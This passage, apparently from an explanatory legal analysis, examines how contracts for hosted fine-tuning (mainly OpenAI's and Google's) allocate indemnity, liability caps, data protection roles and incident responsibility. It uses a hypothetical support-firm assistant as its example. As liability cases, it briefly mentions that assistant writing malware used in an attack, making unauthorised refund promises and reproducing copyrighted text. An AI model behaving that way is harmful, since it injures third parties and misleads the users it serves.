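Fine-tuning narrows the indemnity but doesn't remove it. OpenAI won't pay if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files to generate the disputed output. It also won't pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's filters, or combined the output with products that didn't come from OpenAI. Read literally, the exception for combinations could rule out indemnity in many cases, since the support assistant always combines the model's answers with the firm's own software. The indemnity doesn't cover beta services.

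A separate indemnity covers claims that OpenAI's services themselves infringe. OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms* excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. The 2025 agreement mentions only "modification", and it also excludes claims arising from the customer's content. Whether the modification exclusion covers a hosted fine-tuning job depends on who modified the model, which is also the main uncertainty under the AI Act. Since OpenAI runs the training, it would struggle to attribute the modification to the customer, but it could still argue that the claim arises from the customer's training file.

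Google Cloud also offers two indemnities, one for the data it used to train its models and one for their output, assuming the customer follows responsible practices. Its list of indemnified services refers to "generally available versions" of Gemini. Google introduced reinforcement fine-tuning as a preview, so a customer who uses it should ask Google in writing whether the tuned model qualifies.

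These promises from OpenAI and Google concern intellectual property, so they don't cover malware, injuries or false refund promises. The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is much wider, since it covers any third-party claim related to the customer's application, its content or its breach of the agreement. The wording doesn't require the customer to have done anything wrong.

| What happens | Who pays under OpenAI's terms |
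|---|---|
| The assistant repeats a passage from OpenAI's own training data, and the copyright owner sues the support firm | OpenAI, unless an exception applies |
| The assistant repeats a rival's manual that the firm uploaded without permission | The firm, whichever company the rival sues |
| The assistant promises a refund that the firm's policy doesn't allow, and the user sues the firm | The firm |
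| The assistant writes malware, and the victim sues OpenAI | The firm, through its indemnity |
| The European Commission fines OpenAI over the variant | Probably OpenAI, because the firm's indemnity covers only legal proceedings that a third party files |

The liability cap makes the arrangement more lopsided. Suppose the support firm paid OpenAI $24,000 over the past year, and a manufacturer wins $2 million in damages after an attack using malware the assistant wrote. If the manufacturer sued OpenAI, the firm owes OpenAI the full $2 million, because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If the manufacturer sued the firm, the firm can normally recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI, because the cap is the amount the firm paid in the previous twelve months.

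Even to get that, the firm would have to show that OpenAI broke the contract. Its best argument would rest on OpenAI's guarantee that the services match its documentation, which describes safety checks on every fine-tuned model. OpenAI broke that guarantee if it skipped the checks, but probably not if it ran them and the variant passed, however badly the variant behaved later. OpenAI could also argue that the damages were an indirect loss, which the contract excludes unless OpenAI was grossly negligent.

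A court might not enforce the firm's indemnity in full. California law governs the agreement for customers outside Europe, and California courts generally want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence. If OpenAI had released a variant that failed its own tests, the firm would have a good case for paying less.

The federal agreement leaves out the customer's indemnity. It also removes the liability cap for injuries and deaths caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power may only partly explain the missing indemnity, because US law generally prevents federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. But OpenAI can evidently sell its services without one, and a large private buyer could ask for the same terms.

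Some hosts are more explicit about fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* disclaims any "responsibility or liability to you in connection with the creation of" a fine-tuned model. This clause would cover problems such as an accidental loss of refusals during training.

### When the base model retires

The contract gives a customer little protection when its variant stops being available. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to choose to end the agreement. The customer doesn't get a copy of the variant or free retraining on a newer model. Fees are normally non-refundable, although federal agencies can recover prepaid fees for a service that OpenAI discontinues.

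OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell short of its published minimum. This might give customers a claim, because the services agreement guarantees that the services will match the documentation. OpenAI could answer that a notice policy isn't part of how the services work. The claim may not be worth pursuing anyway, because the contract excludes lost profits and caps other damages.

OpenAI says that developers can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, and it directs them to its sales team. It doesn't say whether this option covers fine-tuned variants.

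Under a 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google could keep the tuning data alongside the tuned model so that it could retrain when the supported models changed, and it deleted the data when the customer deleted the model. This makes replacing a tuned model easier, but the host holds the customer's conversations for longer.

### Confidential data that the host has to check

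OpenAI treats the support firm's uploads as confidential, but may show them to employees and contractors who need to know what they contain. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* adds that OpenAI may run business data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to understand how customers use its services. If OpenAI suspends a customer or ends the customer's contract, it may also share information about abusive material when reasonably necessary to protect other people.

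A host that promised never to look at customers' training data would lose some of its best checks, such as auditing agents that read the training file. But the support firm's archive may contain bank details or a message from someone in distress, and each additional person with access could leak them.

A sensible compromise would be for software to read every file and for people to open only the examples it flags, with a record of who looked at what. The firm can also remove names and account numbers before uploading the files, since the assistant doesn't need to learn them. Some conversations will still identify the writer through the events they describe, so the firm should leave those out if it doesn't need them.

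The host might delete the evidence before anybody traces an incident to a harmful variant. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. It may keep content that broke the rules, but a harmless-looking file can produce a harmful variant, and such a file wouldn't qualify for that exception.

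### A data processor can still be a model provider

EU data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI (2025) describes itself as a processor in its data processing addendum, in force since January 2026. It promises to handle personal data only on the customer's instructions, which include the contract and the choices the customer makes in OpenAI's tools. The support firm gives such an instruction when it creates a fine-tuning job.

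The addendum covers only personal data, so this language gives OpenAI little support for arguing that it only follows instructions, and that the firm had the model developed, in order to avoid being the variant's provider. If the firm removed all personal data from its file, OpenAI would no longer be a processor for that file, but it would run the same training and keep the same kind of variant. It would be strange if removing personal data changed who provided the model. The services agreement also calls the parties independent contractors and says neither is the other's agent.

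Screening is harder to fit into the processor's role. Formally, the firm instructs OpenAI to screen its data, because the instructions include an agreement that allows OpenAI to prevent abuse. But OpenAI designs the checks and sets their thresholds, and it would run them whether or not the firm wanted them. A regulator could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was a controller for the screening. OpenAI would then need its own legal basis for the screening and would be directly responsible for it.

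These roles also have limits when people ask for their personal data to be deleted. If a former customer asks OpenAI to erase an old complaint, OpenAI may redirect the request to the support firm. The firm can delete the conversation from its file but can't remove it from the weights. If the variant has memorised the complaint, the firm may have to delete it and train another, but OpenAI will soon stop allowing the firm to train new ones.

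### Orrick's clauses when the developer runs the job

Orrick recommends contract clauses for model developers that stay responsible for changes others make. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning already has much of what these clauses would give it.

| Recommended clause | What the host already has | What it still needs from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports of modifications | The date, file and settings of every job | Notice of a new use, such as a support assistant that starts to decide who gets credit |
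| Audit rights | The file, the variant and the requests it receives | Evidence of permission to use the data, if a dispute arises |
| Documentation for the AI Act | The training method and the amount of computation | Where the data came from, and what the customer removed |
| Repayment of the cost of updating documents | Control over the price of fine-tuning | Extra payment for unusual jobs only |
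| Indemnity for regulatory fines | Nothing | A promise to pay if the customer's breach led to the fine |
| Limits on permitted changes | Control over models, methods and files | A promise not to hide harmful data or use the variant for banned purposes |

The most useful clause for a host is a duty to report changes of use. OpenAI can see the support firm's requests, but it might not realise that answers about late invoices had begun to determine which customers could pay in instalments. The firm would know at once, so the contract could require it to tell OpenAI before making the change.

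Audit rights are less important. OpenAI's agreement doesn't include a general right to inspect the customer's offices. Such inspections would be expensive, and OpenAI would learn little about the variant from them. The agreement does give the customer access to audit reports on OpenAI's security and, where data protection law requires it, a yearly inspection of OpenAI at the customer's expense.

Orrick also suggests a clause that makes a customer the provider if it releases a modified model under its own name. Customers of hosted fine-tuning can't release the weights, but the clause might still be useful against a customer that resells access to its variant as a model. The developer would do better to prohibit such resale or negotiate separate terms for it.

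### When a cloud company hosts another developer's model

A customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on Microsoft's Foundry deals with Microsoft. Tessl notes that companies similarly fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. The cloud company receives the training file and runs the job. The developer sees the file only if its own agreement with the cloud company allows it, and the customer is not a party to that agreement. The support firm should ask the cloud company whether the developer can see the firm's conversations or the safety test results.

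OpenAI's services agreement covers what customers buy through an OpenAI account, so its indemnity doesn't automatically apply when they use the model on Foundry. Customers there have to rely on Microsoft's terms for protection. This arrangement may become more common for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Changelog* now links to guides for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, although customers who can use a model there can't necessarily fine-tune it.

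The cloud company can stop a variant most quickly because it runs the servers. The customer can delete the variant or stop calling it. The developer would normally have to ask the cloud company to block a customer or withdraw the model. For example, Microsoft will keep some fine-tuned GPT models running for months after OpenAI retires them. If OpenAI found a serious fault in GPT-4o during that time, it would normally need Microsoft's help to stop customers' variants.

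If the developer remains the provider under the AI Act, it still needs most of Orrick's clauses, but in its contract with the cloud company. It needs to know how many customers fine-tune its model, what the safety tests find, and when an incident occurs. The reporting deadlines in the Code of Practice start only when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a cloud company that took a month to pass on a complaint would delay the report while the harm continued.

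Summaries of test results would usually be enough for this, so the developer wouldn't need every customer's training file and the cloud company could keep its promise of confidentiality. For a serious incident, the contract should let the developer examine the variant or have the cloud company run the tests the developer requests. Otherwise each company could have only part of the evidence, and nobody could establish what went wrong.

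### What the parties cannot agree away

OpenAI and the support firm could sign a contract that named the firm as the provider of its variant, but the Commission could ignore it, because provider status, like developer status under US laws, depends on what each company did. Contracts still matter as evidence, so a clause might affect who counts as the provider or developer if it gave the customer real authority over the training rather than just a new title.

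The contract also cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. A person injured by a product can still sue the manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive, whatever the companies have agreed. The contract only determines whether one company can recover the compensation from the other. The injured person cannot rely on OpenAI's agreement either, because it excludes any rights for third parties.

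Dividing the cost fairly requires knowing what caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model and giving it the same prompts as the modified version. If the base model behaves well, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer's changes or use of the model. This works for an open-weight model that the customer retrained alone. In a hosted job, the comparison would show that the problem arose during fine-tuning but not which company was at fault, because the customer chose the data and the host ran the training and approved the result. Investigators would still have to ask whether the data was bad, whether the host's tests were adequate, and whether either company ignored a warning.

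OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes with its customers to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The support firm and OpenAI could therefore resolve who should pay for a faulty variant without the public or other customers learning anything from the case.

An indemnity is also worth no more than the customer can pay. If the support firm has $300,000 and no insurance, OpenAI could recover at most that much of the manufacturer's $2 million, and might have to share it with the firm's other creditors, so OpenAI would bear at least $1.7 million of the loss. A promise to cover regulatory fines would be even less useful, since the AI Act's maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or more.

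A host could require customers to carry insurance, but the premium might cost far more than a $51 fine-tuning job. When the customer is small, testing the fine-tuned model for a dollar or two will usually protect the host better than an unlimited indemnity, because the host can block a dangerous model before anyone has a reason to sue.
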